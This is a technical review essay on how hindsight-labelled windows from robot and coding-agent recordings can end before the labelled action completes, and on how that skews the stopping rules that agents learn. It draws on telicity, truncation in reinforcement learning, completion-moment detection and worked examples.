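# Labelled windows that end mid-action and the stopping conditions agents learn from them

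## Describing behaviour afterwards, and what it means for an agent to stop

Hindsight labelling produces training data for agents that follow instructions. An agent acts, or a human operator steers a robot by remote control, and afterwards a teacher describes what happened. The description serves as the instruction for those actions. If someone asks a robot arm to push the red block and the arm pushes the blue one, the teacher writes "push the blue block", which turns a failed attempt at one instruction into a correct example of another. The teacher can be a person or a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text.

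The main attraction of describing behaviour afterwards is that almost anyone can watch a robot and write down what it did. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) compares this with the two usual ways of training an agent. In imitation learning, somebody has to demonstrate the right behaviour, which for a robot means knowing how to operate it. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward and typically needs a great many trials, because a single number carries little information.

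*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced the interactive form of the method. In each round of training, the agent receives a request and acts, a teacher describes what it did, and the agent trains on its actions as if the description had been the request. It never receives a reward or a demonstration. In one example, the request is to enter a house, go left and stop outside the bathroom. The untrained agent takes a different route, which the teacher describes as going through a living room towards a pool table and stopping in a doorway. The agent then trains on that route with the teacher's description as the request.

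This only works if the label is true of the behaviour, especially of how it ends. The condition is easiest to see in hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues that relabels failed attempts with goals they did reach. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) adapt it to language in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. They treat a goal $g$ as a test on states of the world, with $f_g(s) = 1$ if the goal holds in state $s$ and $0$ otherwise. For a recording that passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, the teacher has to pick a new goal $g'$ as the label, and that goal must hold in the last state, so that $f_{g'}(s_T) = 1$.

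Their own set-up makes that easy. A simulated agent lifts household objects, and a vision-language model names the object from the final image. An episode ends when the agent lifts something or after 120 seconds, and the researchers discarded the roughly 3% of initial episodes that ran out of time. To save computation, they also kept only the last five seconds of each recording, which preserves the lift at the end.

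### Why long recordings become windows

Much robot data has no such natural ends. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) let a human operator "play" with a simulated robot arm, opening drawers and moving blocks with no assigned task, which produced one long recording. They took short windows from random positions in the recording and asked annotators what instruction would get the agent from the first frame to the last. A window here is any stretch of a longer recording with a start, an end and one label.

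Recordings from real robots are longer. For *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), operators recorded 2,700 hours in sessions of about ten minutes, loosely following prompts such as making a square out of blocks. A single instruction covering ten minutes would be either too vague to learn from or a paragraph long, and the commands people give a robot while it works concern the next few seconds. So 64 annotators watched the sessions, marked the start and end of individual behaviours, and wrote a command for each. They produced 299,000 labelled clips averaging 5.8 seconds.

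Dividing a recording also shows its subgoals, the intermediate results that a longer task requires. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting a cup into a drawer, which involves picking up the cup, opening the drawer and placing the cup inside. An instruction for the whole task does not show where one subgoal ends and the next begins. The paper's dataset adds these boundaries to 1.45 million robot recordings, giving 6.88 million labelled segments over 16,882 hours, or around nine seconds per segment. Careful manual annotation costs the team about 100 dollars per hour of video, which would come to some 1.7 million dollars for the whole collection, so people annotate a few recordings of each task and software transfers the boundaries to the others.

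Other projects use models for the whole job. *MobileEgo Anywhere* (2026) splits 200 hours of first-person video into contiguous spans, and a vision-language model writes a short command for each, such as "transfer dough from metal bowl to large plate". The paper reports no timing defects in 5,249 of these labels and many in a human-annotated comparison set. However, it counts only overlapping spans and spans of zero or negative length as defects, so it would not count a span that ended before the dough reached the plate.

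### How a window can miss its action

Two examples are used from here on. In the first, a robot reaches for a cup, and a window labelled "pick up the cup" ends with the robot's fingers half closed. The second involves a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project. A window from its log, labelled "rename the function", ends after the agent has changed the function's name in the definition but before it has changed the callers, the places elsewhere in the code that still use the old name.

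Both are cut windows because they end before the completion moment of the action in the label, the first moment at which an observer would say the action has reached its goal. In the notation above, $f_{g'}(s_T) = 0$. Nguyen and colleagues state a probabilistic version of the requirement, in which $P_T(d \mid e)$, the probability that the teacher gives description $d$ to execution $e$, should be close to $P^\star(d \mid e)$, the probability that $d$ was the request if an ideal agent produced $e$. The cup example fails this requirement too. An ideal agent asked to "pick up the cup" does not stop with its fingers half closed, so $P^\star$ for that phrase is practically zero.

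Either boundary is acceptable if the label covers only what the window shows, but not if it describes a larger action. "Reach for the cup and begin to grip" would suit the robot's window, and "change the name in the definition" would suit the coding agent's. A mismatch is easier to notice in the robot's case, because half-closed fingers look unfinished in a single frame, whereas a file with a changed definition looks fine until someone searches for the callers. Text edits can be ambiguous even when complete. In a word-editing task, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a teacher who sees "embolden" become "emboldec" could describe the edit as replacing every n with c or as replacing the last letter with c. They show the teacher several edited words at once to narrow this down.

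Something close to the half-closed fingers also occurs in real data. In *RoboDuo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model divide demonstrations of simulated manipulation tasks into single skills, and found that a labelled window usually ends when the robot issues the command, before the effect is complete. They move the end of a grasp to the point where the fingers stop closing, and the end of a placement to the point where the fingers have opened 20 millimetres wider than when they held the object. They remove clips in which the effect never completes. Even the corrected grasp is complete only relative to its label, which in their vocabulary describes moving to an object and grasping it, whereas a clip labelled "pick up the cup" would also need to include the lift.

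Mid-action cuts also occur when the segmentation rule follows something other than the action. *Atomic-WAM* (2026) proposes boundaries where the speed of the robot's hand changes, notes that the resulting clips may break up a complete action, and merges neighbouring clips to fix this. In *SALA* (2026), the long stretches of human video in which a hand simply holds something appear as consecutive four-second segments, so segments end while the person is still holding the object. The harm is probably small, because a hold has no result for the segment to miss.

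A window can also run past the completion moment. Wei and colleagues start a new segment only when the dominant skill changes, and they put preparation, arm repositioning and transitions into a neighbouring segment. A "pick up" segment may therefore include some travel after the pick. The label is usually still true of the last frame, but not if the window runs on until the robot has put the cup down again.

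A window can also contain several actions. Wei and colleagues found segments in the robot dataset RH20T that combine several rounds of picking and placing blocks of different colours. A label that mentions only one block leaves the rest of the behaviour unexplained. If the label covers all the blocks, the segment contains several moments when a placement is completed, but only the last completes the whole task.

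Choosing a better window length does not solve these problems. Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025) explain in *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation* that actions differ too much in duration. A window long enough for the slow actions takes in several quick ones, while a window short enough for the quick actions never contains a whole slow one. They shorten, lengthen or shift correctly bounded segments to create these misfits deliberately, as examples that a segmentation model should reject. A window shifted earlier can have two faults at once, since it includes the end of the previous action and loses the end of its own.

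One way to avoid fixed lengths is to search for complete events. In the annotation procedure in *UniWAM* (2026), a vision-language model first proposes segments for a whole video, then re-examines a local window around each proposed boundary. The model is instructed to return only completed events whose start and end are both visible. It may leave parts of the window unused and split a proposal that contains more than one action. The procedure still depends on the model recognising when an event is complete.

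### Stopping as part of a skill

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the options framework for reinforcement learning, which provides the standard definition of stopping needed to study how a cut window affects an agent's stopping. An option is a skill that can last for many time steps, and it has three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the skill may start. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state while the skill runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the skill ends in each state.

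At each step, the agent picks an action according to $\pi$, the world moves to a new state $s$, and the skill either ends, with probability $\beta(s)$, or continues with another action. Sutton and colleagues describe an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination condition is that the door is open. For the cup, $\beta$ should be near 0 while the fingers are closing and near 1 once the robot is holding the cup clear of the table. For the renamed function, $\beta$ should stay near 0 until no caller uses the old name.

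Small errors in $\beta$ add up, because the agent faces the same decision at every step. The chance that a skill is still running after $k$ steps is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - \beta(s_{t+i})\bigr).$$

If $\beta$ were wrongly 0.1 in each of ten half-closed positions on the way to a firm grip, the robot would get through all ten without stopping only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). These numbers are made up, but they show how a stopping rule can often end an action too early even when stopping is unlikely at any one moment.

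Anyone who builds skills from recordings needs a way to determine the termination rule $\beta$. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) states that a method that creates a new option must define where it starts and terminates as well as learn its policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learned probabilities, thresholds, learned durations and triggers tied to particular events as forms the termination rule can take.

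Many current robot policies have no $\beta$ at all. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions, and as Wang and colleagues note, it continues under the same instruction without checking whether the goal has been met. Something else has to end the action, such as a person giving the next command, a step limit, or a success detector, which is a separate model that estimates from observations whether the robot has carried out the instruction. Here, "stopping rule" means any of these, learned or not.

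### Truncation and termination

A recording can end because the task is over or because someone stopped recording. Reinforcement learning calls these termination and truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, a widely used software interface for training environments, define termination as an end that depends on the state reached, typically success or failure. Truncation is an end imposed from outside, such as a time limit, after which the episode could have continued. In their example, if a car race terminates after a set number of laps, a car may cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends first. If the race is only truncated, the agent should drive as though it will continue. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two signals.

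Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as an end that belongs to the task. Their correction concerns the value of a state, which is the reward an agent can still expect from it. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit,} \end{cases}$$

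where $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of the new state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot earns a reward for lifting the cup and the clock runs out with its fingers half closed. The mistaken target is 0, as if the lift could never follow.

The edge of a window is a truncation in this sense, since the original recording continues past it. Labelling the window with a completed action makes that edge look like a termination. This is the same confusion that Pardo and colleagues describe, but with the opposite effect, because the label makes a half-closed grasp look like success, whereas a mishandled time limit would make it look worthless. The training data usually contains nothing to correct the error. Gymnasium has separate signals for termination and truncation, but the pairs that Lynch and Sermanet train on contain only a recording and an instruction, with no entry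 for why the recording ends.

Even an explicit stop can be ambiguous. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the same stop action marks both the agent's decision to finish and the point where it runs out of allowed steps. Their teacher describes whole executions, so a description can at least include where the agent ended up. But a label on a window from the middle of a longer recording has to describe behaviour that ends at a point the agent never chose.

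An agent trained on windows labelled "pick up the cup" that end with the fingers half closed, or "rename the function" that end with its callers untouched, may learn to stop before reaching the goal. This could happen through a learned stop signal, a success detector, or the recorded actions themselves. These windows may also have very little effect, for instance because enough others show the grasp continuing to the lift. The strength of the evidence for either outcome may differ between robots and coding agents.

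## What labels imply about completion, and where people mark the end of an action

Linguists call a verb phrase telic if the event it names has a built-in end point, and atelic if it doesn't. "Pick up the cup" is telic because the event is over once the cup is up. "Hold the cup" is atelic because a person can stop at any time and will still have held the cup. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Zeno Vendler's 1957 classification of verbs, which Ma and Miyao (2026) describe in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* before testing language models on it. Vendler's "activities", such as running or pushing a cart, are atelic, while his "accomplishments", such as building a house, work towards a result.

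Atelic verbs have what linguists call the sub-interval property. If someone pushes a cart for a minute, they also push it during any ten seconds of that minute, so the label "push the cart" fits a window from anywhere inside the push. But the telic label "pick up the cup" fits only if $e \ge c$, where $e$ is the end of the window and $c$ is the moment of completion, so only telic labels can produce cut windows.

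Whether an action has an end point depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb. "Push the block" is atelic, but "push the block to the corner" is telic. Context can also supply an end point. *CoRE* (2025), a study of how language models reason about the outcomes of events, treats "Sam slept well" as an accomplishment because sleeping well was Sam's goal. People do not fully agree on whether phrases in isolation are telic. In *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025), annotators sorted 157 everyday actions into telic and atelic. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

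The English progressive describes an action under way, and with a telic verb it does not entail that the action was completed. "She was crossing the street" does not entail that she crossed it, since she may have turned back halfway, whereas "She was pushing a cart" does entail that she pushed a cart. The linguist David Dowty analysed this "imperfective paradox" in 1977 and 1979. As Ma and Miyao summarise his account, a progressive sentence is true if the event reaches its end in every "inertia world", meaning every way things could continue without interruption, and the real world need not be one of these.

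On this account, "the robot is picking up the cup" is already true when the fingers are half closed, as long as the robot would lift the cup if nothing interfered. An annotator who sees only the cut window can therefore describe it truthfully with a telic verb, but this causes a problem when the description is used as an instruction.

### From description to command

English commands don't ordinarily use the progressive, as in "be picking up the cup". Suppose one annotator sees the fingers begin to close and thinks "it was picking up the cup", while another sees the cup leave the table and thinks "it picked up the cup". Both will write "pick up the cup", which, as a command, means to complete the action. Similarly, "was renaming the function" and "renamed the function" become "rename the function". Nothing in the resulting training pair shows whether the annotator saw the action in progress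 or completed.

An annotator can avoid this by naming a smaller action or by using an atelic verb, as in "move towards the cup". Either takes some care, particularly if the annotator has already guessed what the operator was trying to do. That guess is often correct, since a competent operator usually does lift the cup a moment after the window ends, but "pick up the cup" is still a false description of the window itself.

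### Random windows and windows that annotators choose

Lynch and Sermanet showed annotators windows of one to two seconds and asked which instruction would lead from the first frame to the last. If every annotator took the question literally, no label would describe an action that continues past the end of its window. For example, "pick up the cup" would be wrong for a window that ends with the fingers half closed, because a robot following that instruction would continue past the last frame. But the annotators were untrained and could phrase the instruction however they liked, and an instruction that stops at half-closed fingers is awkward to write.

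Annotators probably faced this choice often. A random window ends at a random time, so the chance that it ends mid-action is the share of the recording during which some action is under way. An operator who moves continuously from drawer to block to button spends most of the time partway through an action, so most random windows would end mid-action. Whether they count as cut windows depends on whether the annotator names the unfinished action, describes only the visible part of it, or names something that finished earlier in the window.

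This mismatch arises only when the goal is put into words. Lynch and Sermanet paired less than 1% of their data with language, and for the rest they used the last frame of each window as the goal image. In the earlier notation, this guarantees $f_{g'}(s_T) = 1$, because the goal is the final state itself. If a window ends with the fingers half closed, the goal image shows them half closed.

Lynch and Sermanet collected the instructions for their tests in the same way, except that the annotators watched videos of completed tasks instead of random windows. The same phrase could therefore refer to part of a task in training and to the whole task in testing. Their agents still followed many of the test instructions.

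Lynch and colleagues dropped random windows for *Interactive Language* because a random window may contain nothing worth describing, and because the method is sensitive to the window's length, which has to be fixed in advance. Instead, annotators chose the boundaries themselves, picking out 24 coherent behaviours in each recording. The researchers then compared both kinds of label with the commands people gave the robot in real tests.

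| Source of the instructions | Involve contact | Directed at an object or location | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 86% | 47% | 16% |
| Windows chosen by annotators | 91% | 83% | under 1% |
| Commands in real tests | 89% | 84% | under 1% |

When annotators chose the boundaries, their instructions were much closer to the ones people use. A random window can include the end of one action and the start of the next, which explains the compound instructions.

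However, the comparison does not count unfinished actions, and their number is hard to infer from the other figures. The 47%, for example, could be low partly because many annotators labelled carefully. An annotator who sees only the middle of a push might write "move left a little", which names no object or location but is true of the window. If these annotators guessed the goal instead and wrote "push the star to the corner", more instructions would name an object or location, but more windows would also end before the labelled action was complete.

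Annotators who choose the boundaries have less reason to guess, because they can end the clip where the action finishes. They also do not have to label everything. The clips in *Interactive Language* add up to 488 of the 2,700 recorded hours, mainly because annotation was slower than operating the robots. But annotators can still mark the end too early, and the agreement with real commands concerns only the wording of the instructions.

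### Labelling phone screens by their result

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to phones. Raters first carried out whole tasks on an emulated phone, such as showing next week's schedule in a calendar, and pressed a button to mark each task as complete or impossible. They then went back through the recordings and labelled at least three shorter sequences from each, around two to five screens long, as single steps. This produced 26,303 single-step episodes, averaging 3.3 screens each, out of 715,142 episodes in the dataset.

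The raters had to describe the result of the action and avoid words for gestures, such as "click", "tap" and "scroll down", because software can easily generate labels of that kind. For example, they were to write "disable airplane mode" instead of "tap airplane mode".

Labels that name a result, such as "disable airplane mode", make better instructions than "tap airplane mode" because people ask for results. But a tap is complete as soon as the finger lifts, while airplane mode is off only after the phone responds, and the screen that shows this comes after the tap. A rater who ends the sequence on the screen where the tap happens can accurately label it "tap airplane mode", but would be applying "disable airplane mode" before it is true. The instructions that Rawles and colleagues describe cover the length and wording of the labels, but not whether the last screen must show the result.

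How much this matters depends on what remains to be done. An agent that learned to stop right after tapping the airplane-mode switch would usually get the right result anyway, because the phone does the rest. The risk is greater if the result needs another action. Suppose a rater labels a sequence "add item to cart", but it ends when the shop responds to the tap by asking for a size. The cart will stay empty unless the agent continues. The half-renamed function also needs further action, since its callers will keep the old name until someone edits them.

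The full tasks in the dataset include the opposite situation, in which the goal is already met before the agent does anything and the agent only has to recognise this. For example, if the instruction was to turn off the wifi and the wifi was already off, raters were to mark the task as successful.

### The completion moment in video

Three studies from the University of Bristol try to find the completion moment in video. Heidarivincheh, Mirmehdi and Damen explain in *Detecting the Moment of Completion* (2017) that this moment often differs from the end of the movement. For drinking from a cup, conventional annotation ends the action when the cup is back on the table, but the completion moment is when the person drinks. If the person only pretends to drink, the movement still ends, but there is no completion moment.

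The study uses 414 recordings of six actions: switching a light, plugging something in, opening, pulling, picking up and drinking. About half are incomplete because the researchers made the attempt fail, for instance by locking the drawer a person was about to open. The method assumes that complete and incomplete attempts look alike up to the completion moment. If so, nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded from a window that ends before that moment. For example, a window that ends with a robot's fingers half closed around a cup could come from a robot that lifted the cup a second later or from one that dropped it.

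Heidarivincheh and colleagues trained two models to sort frames into those before and after completion. One was a hidden Markov model that could switch from "before" to "after" only once, and the other was a recurrent neural network. Both placed completion within ten frames of the annotated moment in about 75% of the recordings where the action was completed. They were almost perfect on switching a light, because the whole room changes, and worst on opening, probably because it changes the scene so little. The recurrent network detected a completion in 96.7% of the recordings where there was one, compared with 88.5% for the hidden Markov model, but it was also more likely to detect one in recordings where the action was never completed.

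They then trained the hidden Markov model on complete recordings only. It did slightly better on complete recordings, but it now tended to detect completions in incomplete ones, especially for switching and drinking. The training recordings contained correctly labelled frames from before completion, but these were not enough to teach the model what an unfinished attempt looks like. A success detector trained only on successful demonstrations could have the same weakness.

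*Action Completion* (Heidarivincheh, Mirmehdi and Damen, 2018) extended the work to 16 actions and 1,558 recordings from three public datasets. The action was completed in 1,196 of the recordings. Each action had a fixed definition of completion. An object counted as picked up when it left the surface, and candles as blown out when every flame was gone. The researchers left out the atelic verbs running, laughing and playing the piano, where completion is hard to define or only means that the person stopped.

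The best version of their model correctly classified 88.1% of frames as before or after the completion moment. Its estimate of that moment was within one second of the annotation in 89% of recordings, within half a second in 74%, and on the exact frame in 30.4%. An error of half a second is small for a pole vault, but a robot's fingers may close completely in that time.

In this model, every frame contributes a vote on when the action was or will be completed. Results were best when votes from frames before completion indicated only that it was still to come, while votes from later frames estimated how long ago it had happened. Accuracy fell when the earlier votes also included an estimate of the remaining time. The most precise evidence of when an action finished therefore comes from the frames after it, which a window that ends mid-action does not include.

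In *Weakly-Supervised Completion Moment Detection using Temporal Attention* (2019), Heidarivincheh, Mirmehdi and Damen tried to avoid frame-by-frame annotation, which they describe as expensive, highly subjective and often noisy. They trained their model using only labels for whether each whole recording was complete. On the ten actions with enough incomplete examples, it classified 69.4% of frames correctly, and its estimate of the completion moment was off by an average of 31% of the recording's length. A similar model trained with annotated completion moments classified 87.4% of frames correctly across all 16 actions. The model trained without them classified only 48.6% correctly for picking up objects in one of the more varied datasets.

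Hindsight labels usually provide even less information than this, since a window labelled "pick up the cup" isn't marked as complete or incomplete. Heidarivincheh and colleagues also point out that a standard action classifier would label a pretended pick as a "pick", because the movements are so similar. An automatic labeller that relies on movement could make the same mistake with a window that stops just before the lift.

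### How far people disagree about where an action ends

The Bristol recordings had one annotator each, so they do not show how much annotators differ. Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *Trespassing the Boundaries*, measured this for first-person video of people handling objects. Five people received the name of an action and marked its start and end. The researchers scored each pair of segments by dividing the time both covered by the time at least one covered, so identical segments score 1 and segments that do not overlap score 0. The average score was 0.63. If two segments start together and the longer one lasts two seconds, a score of 0.63 means the other ends about 0.7 seconds earlier.

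Some of this disagreement arises because annotators don't know which parts of an action to count. Average overlap was higher, at 0.83, when another group of annotators followed a scheme based on distinct phases of an action. But the scheme improved agreement only marginally in a set of 45 annotations of two of the actions, collected from crowd workers.

Published datasets have the same inconsistencies. For "pour", one dataset includes picking up the container and putting it down again, while a segment from another starts when there is already oil in the pan. The most relevant example is "cut pepper", which labels both a 3-second segment showing a single slice and an 80-second segment showing someone slicing the whole pepper. The short segment ends mid-action if "cut pepper" means cutting the pepper up, but not if it means cutting into it, and the label could mean either.

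Moltisanti and colleagues also tested whether boundaries affect action classifiers. They trained the classifiers on the original segments, then moved the start and end of the test segments by up to two seconds while keeping an overlap of at least 0.5. On the dataset with the tightest boundaries, a neural network's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.8%. On the least consistent dataset it fell only from 61.2% to 59.6%, which the researchers attributed to the labels already being inconsistent rather than to robustness. However, these experiments tested only whether a classifier could name an action, which it can often do without seeing the action finish.

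Robot recordings contain information that ordinary video lacks, such as the width of the gripper and the forces on the arm. *ATLAS* (Stanovcic, Sliwowski and Lee, 2026) tested whether this information helps people place boundaries. Twelve people with little annotation experience, divided among four software set-ups, marked grasps, lifts, approaches, alignments and releases in three recordings of a robot assembling gears. With the researchers' own tool and video alone, their boundaries averaged 0.31 seconds from those of two experts. When the tool also showed plots of force and gripper width, the difference fell to 0.06 seconds, but each action took 18.5 seconds to annotate instead of 11. The two experts differed from each other by 0.033 seconds.

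Software can add much larger errors. In one of the other tools, whose timeline moves in whole seconds, the average distance was 1.59 seconds. The exact values are uncertain because there were so few annotators per set-up, but the advantage of the sensor plots is large and makes sense, since a plot of gripper width shows whether the fingers have stopped closing and video may not. The study measures distance without direction, so it does not show whether annotators tend to end actions too early, which produces cut windows, or too late, which does not.

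### Whether models can tell finished from unfinished actions

Models now write many labels that people used to write. A model that labels a coding agent's log works largely from text, such as a note that the agent is renaming a function. To label the log correctly, the model must not take the progressive "is renaming" as evidence that the renaming is finished.

Ma and Miyao tested whether models take an action described as in progress to have been completed, using 400 short examples built from 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs. Given "The carpenter was building a gazebo", a model had to judge whether "The carpenter built a gazebo" was true, false or unknown. The correct answer is "unknown". Six of seven open-weight models answered "true" at least 94% of the time, and the seventh, Qwen2.5, did so 53% of the time. Even with an added clause about a storm destroying the frame before the roof was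 on, the models still answered "true" in 46% to 75% of cases.

Prompting the models to be more careful did not solve the problem. When told to imagine three ways the event could be interrupted, five of the seven almost stopped making the mistake. But those five then mostly failed to infer that someone who "was running" ran. The prompt had made them less likely to draw the inference from any progressive sentence, whether or not the verb had an end point.

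All seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and are old by current standards. In a separate test of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the smallest always inferred completion, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered "unknown" 91% of the time. A much larger current model may therefore rarely make this mistake with such simple sentences. A long log is harder because the evidence that a task is unfinished may be many steps away from the note about it.

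With video, a model has to see whether the action was completed. Loginova and Ortega Loguinova wrote 3,739 multiple-choice questions about 400 household videos, in English, Italian, Russian and Japanese. Some answer options described the correct action in the wrong form, for example "was opening the door" instead of "opened the door". People answered 93% of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, reached 43% in English and 47% in Russian, compared with 25% for guessing. In about 22% of the English questions, it chose the correct action in the wrong form. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose completed actions over ongoing ones.

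A bias in this direction would produce cut windows, but the test does not isolate it well. The verb form in the question indicates the verb form of the answer, since "What did the person do?" calls for "opened" and "What was the person doing?" calls for "was opening". A model can therefore fail because it overlooked the grammar, even if it judged the video correctly. Some models, including GPT-4o, also received only one frame every three seconds, so a door could open between two frames. These models are well behind current ones, as are those in the text experiment.

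The newest evidence comes from recordings of real robots. For *Event2Reward* (2026), Nie, Fan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol find the points where progress stalled, reversed or recovered, such as when a cup slipped from the gripper. The model first scanned each recording coarsely, then looked more closely at the frames around each candidate event. People annotated the same recordings without seeing the model's answers. On 8,146 recordings from one source, they agreed with the model on the main event category 87.56% of the time.

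The model was usually right, but when its version differed from a person's, the person was right far more often. A third reviewer examined 1,370 recordings in which the two versions conflicted or lacked required information, and supported the human version in 1,079 and the model's in 230. In most of the others, both needed correction. Of 800 recordings checked where the two versions had agreed, only 26 needed changes.

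These figures are much better than the 2025 results, although the task is not the same. Telling a stall from a drop requires a judgement about progress towards a goal, which is close to judging completion. Nie and colleagues note that agreement on the category does not mean agreement on the timing. Their threshold for sending a timing difference to the reviewer was 10% of the recording's length. In a 30-second recording, the two versions could therefore place the same event almost three seconds apart, which is longer than one of Lynch and Sermanet's windows, without triggering a review.

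None of these labelling studies counts how often the last frame of a labelled window falls short of what the label describes. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' observation that a model's windows usually end before the effect is complete. Such a count would take fairly little work, since an annotator would only have to compare each window's last frame with its label. It would not by itself show whether an agent trained on the labels stops early, because that also depends on how the agent's training uses the end of each window.

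## How a cut window changes what an agent learns about stopping

If a window labelled "pick up the cup" ends with the fingers half closed, the recorded actions are still correct. The effect on an agent depends on how the training method treats the end of the window. There are five main possibilities. Here $e$ is the window's last step, $l$ is its label, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

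| How training uses the end of the window | Training target | What a half-closed grasp can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Last step as a stop label | $\beta = 1$ at step $e$, $\beta = 0$ before it | Stop here |
| Last frame as an example of success | $R(s_0, s_e, l) = 1$ | This counts as picking up the cup |
| Cut as the end of the task | $r$ instead of $r + \gamma\,\hat v(s_e)$ | Nothing of value comes after this |
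| Padding after the cut | $a_e$ repeated for later steps | Hold still |
| Nothing after the cut | Only actions up to step $e$ | Nothing about how to finish |

A single window can be harmless under one of these methods and damaging under another.

### The last step as a stop label

The most direct way to learn a termination condition $\beta$ is to treat it as a yes-or-no prediction at every step. The target is 1 at the last step of each window and 0 at all earlier steps.

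*SEES* (2026), a system that splits long simulated kitchen tasks into short ones, uses a version of this. It adds a stop output to a vision-language-action model and treats the last frame of a short demonstration as the moment of completion. For longer recordings, it uses the recorded boundaries between subtasks. The target for the stop output rises from 0 to 1 over 32 frames centred on the completion frame, so the 16 frames before completion also get a partial stop label.

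This works well if recordings end when the task does. In an audit of 243 attempts at short tasks, the stop output had a false-success rate of 3.3%, compared with 17.7% for a general vision-language model that judged the same attempts from camera images. But if a recording ends early, the same rule labels an unfinished state as complete.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the mechanism works. Suppose a complete grasp takes 10 steps, and the training data contains 100 windows labelled "pick up the cup". Of these, 70 run to step 10, while 5 end at each of steps 4 to 9. A model that fits this data perfectly learns to stop at step $k$ with probability

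$$\beta_k = \frac{\text{windows that end at step } k}{\text{windows that reach step } k}.$$

| Step | Windows that reach it | Windows that end there | Learned chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 90 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 7 | 85 | 5 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 80 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 75 | 5 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 1 |

The result depends on how the agent turns these probabilities into decisions. If it samples from them, for example stopping at step 4 one time in twenty, it finishes 70% of its grasps, the same as the share of complete windows. A task that requires five such actions in a row then succeeds only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). But if the agent stops only when the probability is above 0.5, it never stops early, even though 30 of its 100 training examples were wrong.

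Now suppose 60 of the 100 windows end at step 7 and the other 40 are complete. The chance of stopping at step 7 is 0.6, so the agent with the threshold stops there every time and never picks up a cup. The sampling agent finishes 40% of its grasps, but only 1% of chains of five grasps.

For the sampling agent, only the total share of cut windows matters. The threshold agent's behaviour depends on how many cuts fall at the same step, and it changes abruptly. The agent finishes every grasp with 49 cuts at step 7 and none with 51. If the cuts are scattered, it can still finish every grasp with far more of them. With 14 at each of steps 4 to 9, or 84 in total, the highest probability of stopping at any of those steps is 14/30, or 0.47, so it never stops early. With 15 at each step, it stops at step 9.

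Random windows are likely to cut actions at scattered points. Cuts are more likely to be concentrated when a rule or a labelling habit puts the boundary at a recognisable event, such as the robot's command to close its fingers. A consistent boundary makes the error harder for the agent to average out when it cuts an action short, even though consistency is usually a sign of careful annotation.

### What changes the numbers in practice

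A real agent decides from camera images rather than a step counter. If steps 6, 7 and 8 look the same to it, it learns one stopping probability for all three. In the example with 60 cuts at step 7, the windows pass through these steps 240 times and end there 60 times, so the probability is 0.25. The threshold agent would then no longer stop early. An agent that distinguishes states poorly may therefore be less affected by cuts at a single point.

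The opposite can happen if the agent picks up on a detail that the cut windows share. Suppose only 30 of the 100 windows end at step 7, but all 30 have the label "grab the cup", and only 10 complete windows use that wording. The chance of stopping at step 7 is then 0.75 when someone says "grab the cup", which the average of 0.3 over the whole dataset would hide.

If the agent samples whether to stop at each step, moving more slowly than the operator also makes it less likely to finish the grasp. At half the operator's speed, it spends twice as many steps in each half-closed position, and its chance of finishing falls from 70% to 49%.

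Training choices can also raise the probabilities. Most steps in a window are not the last one, so developers often give the rare stop labels extra weight. If each stop label counts $w$ times as much as a "continue" label, a model that would have learned $\beta$ learns

$$\frac{w\beta}{w\beta + 1 - \beta}$$

instead. The invented data has 100 last steps and 795 others, so a weight of 8 roughly balances them and raises the chance of stopping at step 4 from 0.05 to 0.30. A weight of 50 would raise it to 0.72, enough to make the threshold agent stop at step 4. *SEES* adjusts its weight automatically, up to a maximum of 50. But it declares a task complete only after the output has been at least 0.95 for three steps in a row, which gives it considerable protection against scattered cuts.

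A threshold that is too strict can keep a robot from stopping. *SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that packed salads and sweets. Its model estimates the probability that the current subtask is still under way, and the robot moves on when this falls below 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the robot rarely stopped at all, while a threshold that was too high often made it stop prematurely.

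In this experiment, people labelled every frame instead of taking labels from the ends of windows. They counted a subtask as complete only when the object was in the container and the gripper had fully opened and no longer touched the container. Early stopping can therefore occur even with careful labels, so seeing it in a robot is not by itself evidence of cut windows.

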